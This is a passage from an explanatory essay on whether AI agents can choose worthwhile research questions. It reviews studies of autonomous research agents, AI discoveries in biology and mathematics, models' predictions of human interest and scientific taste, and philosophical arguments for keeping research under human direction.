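Four of the five studies relied on a new kind of satellite data in which an AI model summarises each place in each year as a list of numbers. In every run, the technologies the agent listed included one such collection, AlphaEarth, and an AI weather model called GenCast. The first obvious idea was always about heat, and the last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands. Fujimura had kept the runs separate, so the agent wasn't copying its earlier work.

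The procedure explains much of this. AlphaEarth is one of the few technologies that are recent, free to use and suited to problems whose answers can be checked against public records. In the last run, the agent's second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates overlapping sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't get access to the software. Feasibility didn't count towards the final score, but it determined which questions the agent kept.

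Human researchers also drop projects for lack of data, but they can sometimes spend a year collecting it. These agents had 12 hours and a laptop, and they might have chosen differently with more time or a laboratory. All five runs used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to do the research, so some of the repetition may be specific to that model.

The critic, GPT-6 Astra, made 119 points about the questions it saw, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least partly. The criticism changed what the studies measured and compared, but not which question the agent chose. Fujimura had limited the critic's influence by telling the agent not to base its choice on the critic's rankings or new topics.

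Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and Muse Wonder 4.1, and both rated them as more correct than original. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. No person has yet evaluated the papers, and AI reviewers may not share human standards, so the scores are a rough guide at best. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't settled in advance.

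Fujimura also departed slightly from the commitment to report everything. The original plan was to count five runs after a pilot, but after seeing three results, Fujimura decided to include the pilot and cancel the last planned run. The cancelled run could hardly have changed the overall pattern, and the paper discloses the change. It also discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, which managed the runs, wrote the paper's first draft.

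### A search for "interesting" enzymes

Anthropic gave its agents a narrower area and much more computing power. In September 2026 it announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the scientists asked for a search of a massive database of genetic sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they also told the agents to look for unknown partner genes beside the gene for the enzyme, since neighbouring genes can work together.

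About 950 agents then searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and narrowed them down to 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent sent another to examine the stretch of DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the stretch as a plain string of letters and noticed a short sequence that repeated, with longer gaps in between. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

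SMARTmania points out that the instructions hadn't mentioned repeats. The agent noticed something it wasn't looking for and followed it up, which most of Engländer and colleagues' agents failed to do with a solution file in plain view. But one success among 950 agents doesn't show that such noticing is common, and there is no count of the promising patterns the others missed.

People decided to search for reverse transcriptases, the agents chose which leads to follow, and people then decided what to test in the laboratory and what to announce. Anthropic presented the result as coming from one of its first biology programmes, and a company is more likely to publicise a programme that finds something. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, told CNN, in a report that Scripps News republished, that this was a real shift from asking AI to analyse a dataset because the agents used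 their own judgement about what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin stressed the human contribution. Four of the six people who wrote up the work are senior molecular biologists, and he thinks such systems are best at grunt work under expert direction.

Their views are compatible. The biologists apparently narrowed the search to a promising area without knowing what was there, and the agent still had to recognise what it found. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, which earned two of them a Nobel Prize. An agent trained on human writing would have read a great deal about CRISPR and about why repeats near a gene can matter. It is less clear that it would have stopped to examine a pattern unlike anything biologists had already celebrated.

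The agent may also have had more specific help. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had described essentially the same finding in unpublished research and shared drafts with Claude through his private account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, but finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests. If his research reached the model, the agent might have recognised the pattern partly because a person had already found it interesting.

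Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Human-led laboratory work showed that cells make a set of short RNA molecules from the repeats, somewhat as in CRISPR, but the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. Sudre remarked that most of the work in science is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Experts thought the agents' choice was worth investigating further, but people are still doing the experiments needed to tell whether it was important.

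### Who chose the mathematics problems

An AI that produces many results can seem to have a research programme of its own. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that was not publicly available. They form 372 families of related results and include claimed solutions to some famous problems, such as the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s.

OpenAI, not the model, supplied these problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 of them during an evaluation, and that it had expanded such evaluations because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* cites OpenAI's statement to Scientific American that nearly every paper came from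 a single prompt to a single agent. The company didn't publish the prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

OpenAI staff then picked the results that seemed especially significant and grouped them into families, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* similarly describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish. So people chose mathematics as the subject, the problems to work on, and the results to release.

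OpenAI had done much the same two months earlier, when it asked a version of its model Astra to attempt a set of open problems and announced ten solutions. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said it had tried other major problems without success. thezvi commented in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that getting such a result often requires only asking the right question and letting the model work.

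If that is right, choosing questions will become a larger part of what mathematicians contribute, at least until models can do it too. A list of open problems already reflects a great deal of human judgement, because someone thought each problem worth stating and others thought it worth passing on. Solving every problem on the list would show that a model can answer questions mathematicians value, but not whether it would have chosen similar ones. To test that, someone could give the model a field with no list of problems, ask which theorems it would try to prove, and have mathematicians judge its choices before anyone knew the answers.

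### Conversations with no subject

Researchers can also let two copies of a model talk to each other without assigning a subject. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and tests. Given little or no instruction about what to discuss, the copies nearly always turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. As the conversations went on, they often expressed gratitude and then moved to spiritual themes such as cosmic unity.

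People have written about these subjects for thousands of years, so the model's interest in them is a familiar human one, although few people talk about them so consistently. A small initial leaning could explain the drift. If one copy mentions its own existence and the other responds warmly, each reply makes the next more likely to continue in the same direction. Two people might do the same, but they usually have different interests, and hunger or another topic they wanted to discuss can interrupt them.

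The conversations are better evidence of what the model tends to talk about than of what it wants to find out. Neither copy could run an experiment, and thanking each other didn't answer any questions. When a later Claude model had an island to explore, it spent much of its time stacking and throwing cubes. What an AI does without instructions seems to depend heavily on what is available to it, which in these cases was another copy of itself or movable objects.

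### Narrower science before the machines choose

AI can steer research towards well-documented subjects even when people choose the topics. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63% with the adoption of AI. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as evidence that AI draws research towards problems with plenty of data.

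People chose the topics of those papers, so the figures describe how scientists behave when they have a powerful tool rather than what AI would choose to study. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from others in ambition, funding or field, which could account for some of the difference in papers and citations. A contraction of 4.63% is modest, though it would matter if it continued or if the lost topics were important.

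Bisht and colleagues explain the narrowing as a case of the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. Their example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A program can generate materials that should conduct ions well, because conductivity is a number it can aim for. But finding a material that factories can make cheaply, or one that stays stable where it touches other parts, may matter more than extra conductivity. Before the program starts, somebody has to judge which problem is holding the field back.

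They also distinguish between research that starts from a need and research that starts from a tool and then finds a use for it. Fujimura's five main runs were designed to start from tools, since the agent had to begin with a list of new technologies. An agent that began with the difficulties of farmers or nurses might have asked about problems that lack convenient data. It would then have needed a way to gather data, or permission to stop at a well-argued question.

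Training may narrow the choice further. Developers usually train language models to give answers people prefer, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this favours familiar responses. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the hypotheses were similar in meaning, even on open-ended tasks. Some agreement is reasonable when one hypothesis fits the evidence best, but it is more worrying on open-ended tasks, because a thousand copies of such models could explore fewer directions than a much smaller group of scientists with different training and tastes.

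The evidence so far suggests that AI agents choose familiar subjects with plenty of data. None of them chose anything as strange as counting grains of sand, and even the agent that may have taken topics from its own working conditions proposed standard problems in computer science.

That is only weak evidence against the arguments for alien questions. Fujimura's agents had to discard any question whose answer wouldn't change somebody's decision, which would have removed most questions that people find pointless before anyone saw the final choice. Anthropic's agents were looking for something that biologists would find interesting. The arguments also apply best to a system that follows an intrinsic reward, such as its own learning progress, and none of these projects gave its agents one. An agent that had such a reward, and could drop a subject once it had no more to learn from it, might move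 on from the well-documented problems fairly quickly.

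## Can AI learn what people find interesting without sharing their motives?

An agent that followed only its own learning progress might soon move on to subjects people don't care about, but its designers could also give it predictions of what people would find interesting. The agent wouldn't have to share those interests, just as a film critic who dislikes musicals can still tell which ones will fill cinemas because she knows the audience. Such predictions could supply the weights for importance that the formulas for artificial curiosity lack. A language model might be able to make them, because it has learned from what millions of people wrote about their interests.

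### Filtering out boring tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with agents that learn skills in simulated worlds. Such agents often choose what to practise by learning progress, or how quickly they are improving, which doesn't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one. A robot could spend for ever learning slightly different ways to arrange silverware. Earlier researchers wrote formulas to exclude such tasks, but agents found ways to score well without doing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues expected a language model to do better, because people often write about what interests or bores them.

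They first tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The system has three steps:

1. It measures how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each task, and schedules more practice where the change is fastest.
2. It gives a language model a description of the game and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and asks which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
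3. It multiplies the practice rate of every task that the model labels boring by 0.001.

The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks, which involved gathering materials and making things, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If an agent were improving equally on all the interesting and boring tasks and not at all on the hard ones, it would spend 90/105, or 86%, of its practice on boring tasks without the filter. With the filter, that share would fall to 0.6% if the language model labelled every task correctly. In Crafter and two other simulated environments, agents with the filter did better than agents that followed learning progress alone or practised tasks at random.

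Zhang and colleagues decided themselves which 15 tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were obviously boring. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can draw a distinction nearly anyone would draw, which is much easier than ranking two promising research questions.

A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has a language model invent the tasks. The model can't take in every earlier task at once, so the system finds the most similar ones and checks whether the new task is still interesting compared with them. PowerPlay also invented its own tasks, but it didn't check whether people would find them interesting.

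### How closely do models' ratings match people's?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgements of mathematics problems with those of a group of people, which neither of these systems did. The 63 participants, recruited online, had studied some mathematics at college. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, and rated how interesting and how difficult they were from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American high-school contests or were adapted from them. Twelve language models rated the same problems many times each.

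The models predicted people's average interest fairly well. The squared correlation (R²) between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the R² between the halves was 0.72, so the best models came about as close to the human average as could be expected. But there were only 18 problems, and the researchers included one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", to catch careless participants. This problem is obviously dull, so it may have made the match look closer than it would be among serious problems.

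The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty more closely than people's did. For a typical person, the R² between the two ratings was 0.47, so people found many problems hard but dull, or easy but appealing. For reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, the R² was 0.9 or more. A rule that harder problems are more interesting could work for contest problems but fail for a long, tedious calculation.

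People also disagree with one another, and an average hides this. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, while a model rates it 50 every time. The averages are equal, but two of the model's ratings would have to move by 30 points to match the people's, an average of 20 points across the three ratings. Mishra and colleagues used this measure and found that the two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. A small model from Mistral was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the other eleven models were 15.6 to 21.9 points away, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 among the furthest. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance to 9.1 points. The result was similar when the researchers chose the pool using some of the problems and tested it on the rest.

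To compare people's reasons with models' reasons, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting. The participants rated how important features such as a simple and elegant statement were, and their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers about each feature. The researchers conclude that people and models generally disagree about why problems are interesting. The narrow range of answers is weak support for this, because a single competitor asked 50 times would probably repeat herself too. The narrow range shows that one model is a poor substitute for a group of people, but the model's reasons might still be ordinary for one person.

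Finally, three of the models wrote 90 contest-style problems. The researchers removed those that were contradictory or had no correct answer, and 30 new participants rated a selection of the rest without knowing that a machine had written them. Each model's problems received an average interest rating between 59 and 63 out of 100, so people found many of them reasonably engaging.

The models were much worse at predicting these ratings. Those that had matched people well on the contest problems had no advantage on the machine-written ones. The best model had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings (an R² of about 0.11), and even that could have been due to chance. The wording of human and machine-written problems differs systematically, which may explain the drop. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to invent questions and then pick the ones people would like, because it judges its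 own questions least accurately.

### Learning taste from citations

Research taste is skill at telling in advance which questions and ideas will prove worthwhile. Experienced scientists have it mainly in their own specialities. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train it into language models on a large scale, with citations as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for worth. They define the impact of a paper p as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive,

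I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication and E means the expected value. The training had three stages:

1. From 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024, the researchers made 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Without this matching, a program could do well just by choosing the older paper or the one from the larger field.
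2. A language model, the judge, read the titles and abstracts of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and picked the one it expected to have more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A second model read the title and abstract of a published paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With four ideas there are six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of its three rivals earns 2/3.

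The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of the two versions of the judge got right. The judge had to give a consistent answer when the two papers swapped places, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before training | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| Smaller model, after training | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Larger model, before training | 69.7 | 71.7 |
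| Larger model, after training | 82.7 | 83.1 |

The second column of results is the better evidence, because a language model's training data may include the success of famous older papers but is less likely to include what happened to papers from 2025. Tong and colleagues also report that the judge's skill carried over to fields outside its training and to other measures of how a research community received a paper.

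The special training may matter less than the table suggests. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024, about one point below the best of the specially trained judges. With 1,000 test pairs, chance could account for that difference. Large language models seem to pick up much of this skill from ordinary training.

In one of its successes, the judge compared two papers from July 2025, one about an algorithm for training language models and the other about producing training data. It chose the algorithm, partly because algorithms tend to stay useful for longer in a field where data methods change quickly. This shows that the skill consists of sensible reasoning about what other researchers will use. That reasoning doesn't address whether either paper is correct or whether anyone outside the field has a reason to want the result.

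The idea generator is harder to assess. Tong and colleagues report that its ideas had higher potential impact than those of comparison models, but ideas that haven't been carried out have no citations to count, so the comparison depends on further predictions. The generator was also trained to produce ideas the judge rates highly, and choosing the highest-scoring ideas magnifies any errors in the judge's scores.

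*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write proposals that resemble research published later. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared the model's proposals with ones based on published papers that addressed the same questions. Three students judged each pair, and all three agreed only 5–12% of the time. They would have agreed about 11% of the time by choosing at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie. When both proposals are respectable, reviewers may have hardly any shared taste for a machine to learn.

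### Learning one researcher's taste

Experts may disagree because they see different strengths in a proposal, or because they see the same strengths and value them differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system around the second possibility. It scores every research proposal on six criteria, which are the same for everyone: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then estimates how much a particular researcher cares about each. In simplified form, it predicts that she will prefer proposal A to proposal B if

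w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + R > 0.

Here x₁ to x₆ are A's scores minus B's on the six criteria, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights she gives them. R adjusts for rules that apply only in some contexts, for example if she likes novelty only when the method is simple.

Suppose two researchers agree that proposal A scores two points higher than proposal B on novelty, one point lower on generality, and the same on everything else. The first gives both criteria a weight of 1 and prefers A, because 2 − 1 = 1. The second weights generality three times as heavily and prefers B, because 2 − 3 = −1.

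Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each. Fifteen comparisons are too few to set six weights and a set of rules from scratch, so the system starts with weights that fit the field as a whole and adjusts them for each person. During training, a "teacher" program uses evidence that appeared after a proposal, such as later papers and citations, to correct the written guide the system uses to score proposals. A separate check rejects any correction that gives away the outcome, and the finished system uses only what was known when the proposal was written.

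According to Fan and colleagues, the system captured sharply different tastes, even when two researchers made opposite choices about the same pair. When they built it into a tool for browsing proposals, its personalised rankings were better at bringing up proposals that users went on to inspect, refine or pursue. The sample was small, with seven people from one speciality, and a researcher's engagement with a proposal shows that it appeals to her, not that it will work.

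The result is a problem for an AI judge trained on citations, because the average taste it learns may not match anyone's. If half of a field values novelty most and the other half values generality, an AI that followed the average would recommend compromises that neither half would choose.

### Experts' ratings of machine-written ideas

Researchers can also ask experts to judge an AI's ideas instead of relying on proxies. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in a 2024 study of ideas for getting better results from language models by changing the instructions people give them. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the study involved 104 researchers and 49 proposals from each of three sources: human experts, an AI system that selected its own best ideas, and the same kind of system with a person selecting the ideas. Si and colleagues rewrote the proposals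 in a uniform style, and the reviewers didn't know which source each came from.

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. In 2025 Si and colleagues reported that the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas, as Fujimura notes. A proposal can look novel because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work, and reviewers who see only the proposal can't tell whether that is the reason.

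The AI systems in that study are now old, so its results are weak evidence of how ideas from a 2026 model would fare, but its lesson about ratings still applies. An expert's first impression is another proxy, and an AI that learned to predict first impressions perfectly would also learn to overrate ideas that merely sound new.

Later work has tested AI on each part of the judgement separately. The same survey describes a program that assesses an idea's novelty by comparing it with the ten most relevant earlier papers it can find. Its assessments matched those of experts on 81% of 32 ideas. Novelty is the easiest part to check because there is a written record of earlier ideas. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared several AI judges with a panel of human reviewers on whole proposals. The best judge, a Claude Sonnet model, had a correlation of 0.46 with the panel's average scores and consistently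 rated the proposals too low.

Small numbers of human reviewers are also a problem. When Artiles and colleagues tested ideas that existing researchers would be unlikely to have, they asked ten people with postgraduate degrees to judge how worthwhile the ideas would be to pursue, with only one person reviewing each idea. The graduate students rarely agreed with one another, so ten other people might have ranked the ideas quite differently.

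Some systems avoid part of the difficulty by starting with questions that people have already asked. Techno-Science's *This AI combs through thousands of articles* describes one called FAR, which looks for open problems in published papers and tries to solve them. In a trial on combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and other discrete structures, it kept 4,717 problems that still seemed open and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. Other AI agents accepted 598 of these, and a final filter selected 77 as interesting enough for mathematicians to read. The researchers examined 15 that they found particularly interesting. All were correct, although someone else had obtained one a few months earlier. To judge the filter, mathematicians would also have to read a sample of the 521 answers it rejected.

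Fujimura also points to *After42*, a 2026 study by Fan Nie, Zihao Wang and others, which tests whether an AI's own research questions interest specialists in physics, statistics, mathematics and the theory of computing. The questions come from an agentic workflow, a procedure that language-model agents carry out step by step. Testing questions is more relevant here than testing proposals, because a proposal can be a clever way of answering a question that somebody else chose. Given what Si and colleagues found, it would be worth asking the same experts again after someone had spent a few months on the questions.

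### What better data could fix

The most obvious objection to learning taste from citations is that they measure attention. Researchers cite a paper because they use its method, think it is wrong, or see everyone else citing it. A treatment for a rare disease may earn few citations because few people study the disease, even if the treatment matters a great deal to patients. Tong and colleagues defend citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a standard of taste could emerge from the shared judgment of qualified critics. But citation counts include authors who never judged the paper carefully, and they leave out the doctors, engineers and patients who may have the most use for it.

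Answering this objection requires better data, but not an AI that shares people's motives. Panels of scientists could reassess papers twenty years after publication, and patients could rank questions about their own illnesses. An AI could learn to predict those judgments the same way it learns to predict citations. People would still have to agree on whose judgments to collect.

A related objection is that the written record reflects the interests of those who wrote it. Most people have never published a paper, and even the Quriosity collection of everyday questions is entirely in English. Interviews and surveys could fill some of this gap. Questions that nobody pursued are harder to account for, because an unwritten paper has no citations to count. A funding agency could create the missing evidence by supporting a few projects that the judge had scored poorly, and the judge could then learn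 from any that succeeded.

Predictions that are accurate for ordinary questions may also fail for unusual ones, as they did for the machine-written mathematics problems. Collecting more ratings of unusual questions would help, as would having the program consult people whenever a question looked unlike anything in its training. The raters would need time to understand each question. A person who was asked whether fish oil might relieve Raynaud's disorder, for example, would probably have dismissed the idea until she heard Swanson's reasoning.

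Human interests also change. Tong and colleagues tested their judge only one year beyond its training data, and most papers of 2025 continued the work of 2024. A harder test would be to train a judge only on data up to 1990 and see whether it could pick out the papers from that time that scientists valued in 2020. If it could, there would be much less reason to share Wolfram's doubt that anyone can predict future tastes.

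An AI could also change the interests it was trying to predict. Suppose two topics are equally promising, but the judge rates the first slightly higher. Agents that follow the judge write more papers on the first topic, and those papers cite one another. The next judge is trained on these citations, which make the first topic appear to have more impact, so it rates that topic even higher. Developers could limit this by preserving the part of the record that no AI has influenced, though that part will get smaller and older as more researchers use AI.

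### What data can't supply

People can consult their own reactions to judge what is interesting, which a system that only predicts their interests cannot do. A father whose daughter is ill may hear about a new kind of treatment and know at once what he wants to ask, whereas an AI has to extrapolate from what other parents asked about other treatments. Shared motives therefore help most with questions unlike any on record. They can also mislead, since a critic who loves musicals may overestimate how many the public will want to see. An AI can do a great deal without shared motives, and if it is unsure what the father wants to know, it can usually ask him, though shared motives are an advantage when there is nobody to ask.

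An AI's motives matter more for how it uses its predictions of human interest than for whether it can make them. An AI whose only goal was to make titanium cubes could have a perfect model of human interests and still ignore it whenever using it would interfere with making cubes. Zhang and colleagues didn't face this problem because they connected the language model's output directly to the agent's practice schedule. An agent with more freedom to set its own agenda would need a lasting aim of finding out what people want to know.

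That aim is a motive, but it differs from human curiosity. A reference librarian can spend an afternoon researching a question that bores her because she wants to help the person who asked. She will also tell a reader that his question rests on a mistake, even if he would have been happier with an answer. An agent rewarded only for choosing questions that people rate as interesting has no reason to do the same, unless the raters also learn what its questions led to.

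## Who should choose the questions?

Suppose developers built the AI equivalent of that librarian, a system that accurately predicted what people would find interesting or important and aimed to serve those interests. A government could then let it decide which research to pay for. An accurate enough system could set a good research agenda if all that matters is which questions the agenda contains, but not if people also have to choose the questions themselves.

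### Kitcher's ideal deliberators

Kitcher, who traced significance to human purposes, also proposed a standard for judging a whole society's research. He called science that meets it *well-ordered*. Longino, in *Science and the Common Good*, describes this as science in which democratic deliberation guides the agenda and the applications but not the methods. Kitcher imagined how an ideal group would set the agenda, and the philosopher Dale Jamieson summarised the steps in a 2002 review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*:

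1. Representatives of different views learn what each line of research might achieve and what the other representatives need. They revise their own wishes accordingly, then agree which problems they would like to address and how much weight each deserves.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver what the representatives want.
3. A disinterested arbitrator uses this information to draw up several possible agendas.
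4. The representatives vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Kitcher wanted to avoid both "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever most people want, and elitism, in which scientists or their funders decide. In his ideal, representatives would revise their preferences after learning about other people's needs. For example, a representative who wanted a cure for baldness might ask for a vaccine instead after meeting someone whose town has tuberculosis. Kitcher thought real science falls far short of this ideal. In *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), he complained that about 10% of the world's research resources go to diseases that make up 90% of the burden.

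But Kitcher didn't want anyone to hold this discussion on a large scale. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) quotes his remark that doing so would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and at great expense. He asked only that institutions produce roughly the research that the ideal group would have chosen. Taken literally, this means that science would be well-ordered if an AI reliably produced the right list, even if nobody had discussed anything.

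To meet Kitcher's standard, though, the AI would have to predict what people would want after they had learned about the alternatives and listened to one another. Citations and interest ratings record what they wanted beforehand, and no one has a record of an ideal deliberation that an AI could learn from.

### Objections to the ideal

Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can know what the ideal group would choose. Kitcher followed the political philosopher John Rawls, who also asked what imaginary people would agree to. Rawls's imaginary people only had to pick from a short list of principles of justice, without knowing their own place in society, and philosophers still dispute whether he got their choice right. Kitcher's representatives have the harder task of deciding how much support every available research project should get, on behalf of everyone in the world, including people not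 yet born.

Kitcher claimed that the ideal group would study each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how hard it is to treat. Larroulet Philippi replies that they could just as reasonably choose another rule. Suppose disease A causes 75% of the suffering and disease B causes 25%, but each step of progress against B costs four times as much. Kitcher's rule gives A 75% of the money, a rule of equal effort gives it 50%, and a rule of equal expected results gives it 20%. The description of the ideal group doesn't determine which rule they would adopt.

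Larroulet Philippi thinks a panel of real citizens wouldn't settle the matter, because its members couldn't represent every interest or understand every field. An AI faces a similar difficulty. Researchers could test whether it predicts how the views of real panels change as they learn more, but they couldn't check its forecast for the ideal group.

Jamieson suspected that Kitcher had confused a fair process with good results. The procedure might produce a policy that greatly benefits everyone except the very worst off, who become slightly poorer. The group might also abandon particle physics for efforts to combat ageing. Anyone who rejects these results is judging the agenda by something other than the procedure. The physicist David Goodstein, writing in American Scientist, preferred the existing system because he thought some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions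 and the system tends to find and support those scientists. That may be true of physics, but it doesn't explain why diseases of the poor receive so little money.

Keren (2013) objects in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that the reasons for having a democracy don't apply to an imaginary one. Taking part in decisions may make people better citizens, and voting lets them govern themselves, but people get neither benefit when an official works out how they would have voted. Real democracies also leave many decisions to individuals, who can spend their own money on research that the majority wouldn't choose. And when a question has no practical use, the scientists who would spend their careers on it may have more at stake than everyone else.

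Keren would still use the imaginary deliberation as a warning sign. If its participants wouldn't approve an existing agenda, something may have gone wrong. An AI could help with this more modest task by comparing what a funder supports with what informed people would probably want, and asking the funder to explain the differences.

### The argument for human direction

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that people should direct research anyway. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is for a human community to understand the world, pass that understanding on and use it for its own ends. They would therefore delegate a research task to AI only if it meets two requirements:

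- **Human understanding.** Scientists can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and they keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Heidari and Mohseni divide the direction of research between two groups. Public institutions and the people affected by research decide its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. An AI may suggest questions to either group. Because nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI had ranked first, Heidari and Mohseni ask that a named person answer for the question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. These conditions are easier to check.

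They consider the objection that an AI that understood human values perfectly could make better choices than people do. They reply that communities partly decide what they care about by deliberating, so values aren't fixed facts to be discovered. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

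Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher in support, but the passages that Larroulet Philippi quotes support the opposite view, since Kitcher wanted the right results and was willing to do without the discussion. Keren's argument supports Heidari and Mohseni better. If self-government is part of what makes democracy valuable, a correct forecast can't provide it.

### Does the election analogy hold?

The analogy is persuasive where people deliberate and vote. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders currently choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. An AI would therefore usually be taking over decisions from a committee rather than from the public.

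If an appointed council that had always chosen a town's mayor began following a reliable forecast of how the residents would vote, the town still wouldn't govern itself, but the residents' wishes would count for more than before. Heidari and Mohseni would answer that the town should hold an election, and they want research funders to make deliberation more inclusive. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't show that the council should ignore the forecast in the meantime.

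One advantage of a committee over an AI is that its members can explain a decision to the public, and an elected government can replace them or cut their budget. Heidari and Mohseni note that today's AI systems aren't bound by professional norms and have no reputation to lose if their claims are wrong. A funding committee may be only weakly accountable to voters, but an AI has no accountability to them except through its operator.

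People and AI systems can choose questions together. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that combine the public's preferences and propose agendas, as long as people set the standards, give their reasons for adopting a proposal and reject proposals openly. A funder could publish the AI's proposal beside its own decision. This would make it harder for a committee to favour its friends, and people could still object to either the proposal or the decision.

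### The cost in lives

Insisting on human-led research could delay a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use an AI-discovered treatment as soon as clinical trials show it works, while researchers try to find out why. Doctors used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century and still prescribe lithium without a full explanation of its effects. Such a treatment would be labelled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood.

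They add that using what nobody understands is also dangerous, because people are less able to anticipate and correct its effects. In the extreme, humanity's survival may depend on being able to repair or replace the systems it relies on. In exceptional emergencies, they would let a democratic process suspend the requirement of human understanding if researchers disclose the suspension and try to understand the results later. They concede that the requirement still has a cost, since money spent on explaining a treatment that works can't fund the search for another.

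Most of these replies concern understanding. The emergency procedure still leaves people directing the research, and choosing what to study can also take time. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a month and an AI immediately identifies the best line of research. If a panel takes six months to approve it, and this delays the cure by six months, 6,000 more people die. A panel that had approved such work in advance, within limits it set, would cause almost no delay. Much of the objection is therefore to slow procedures, which people can change without giving up control.

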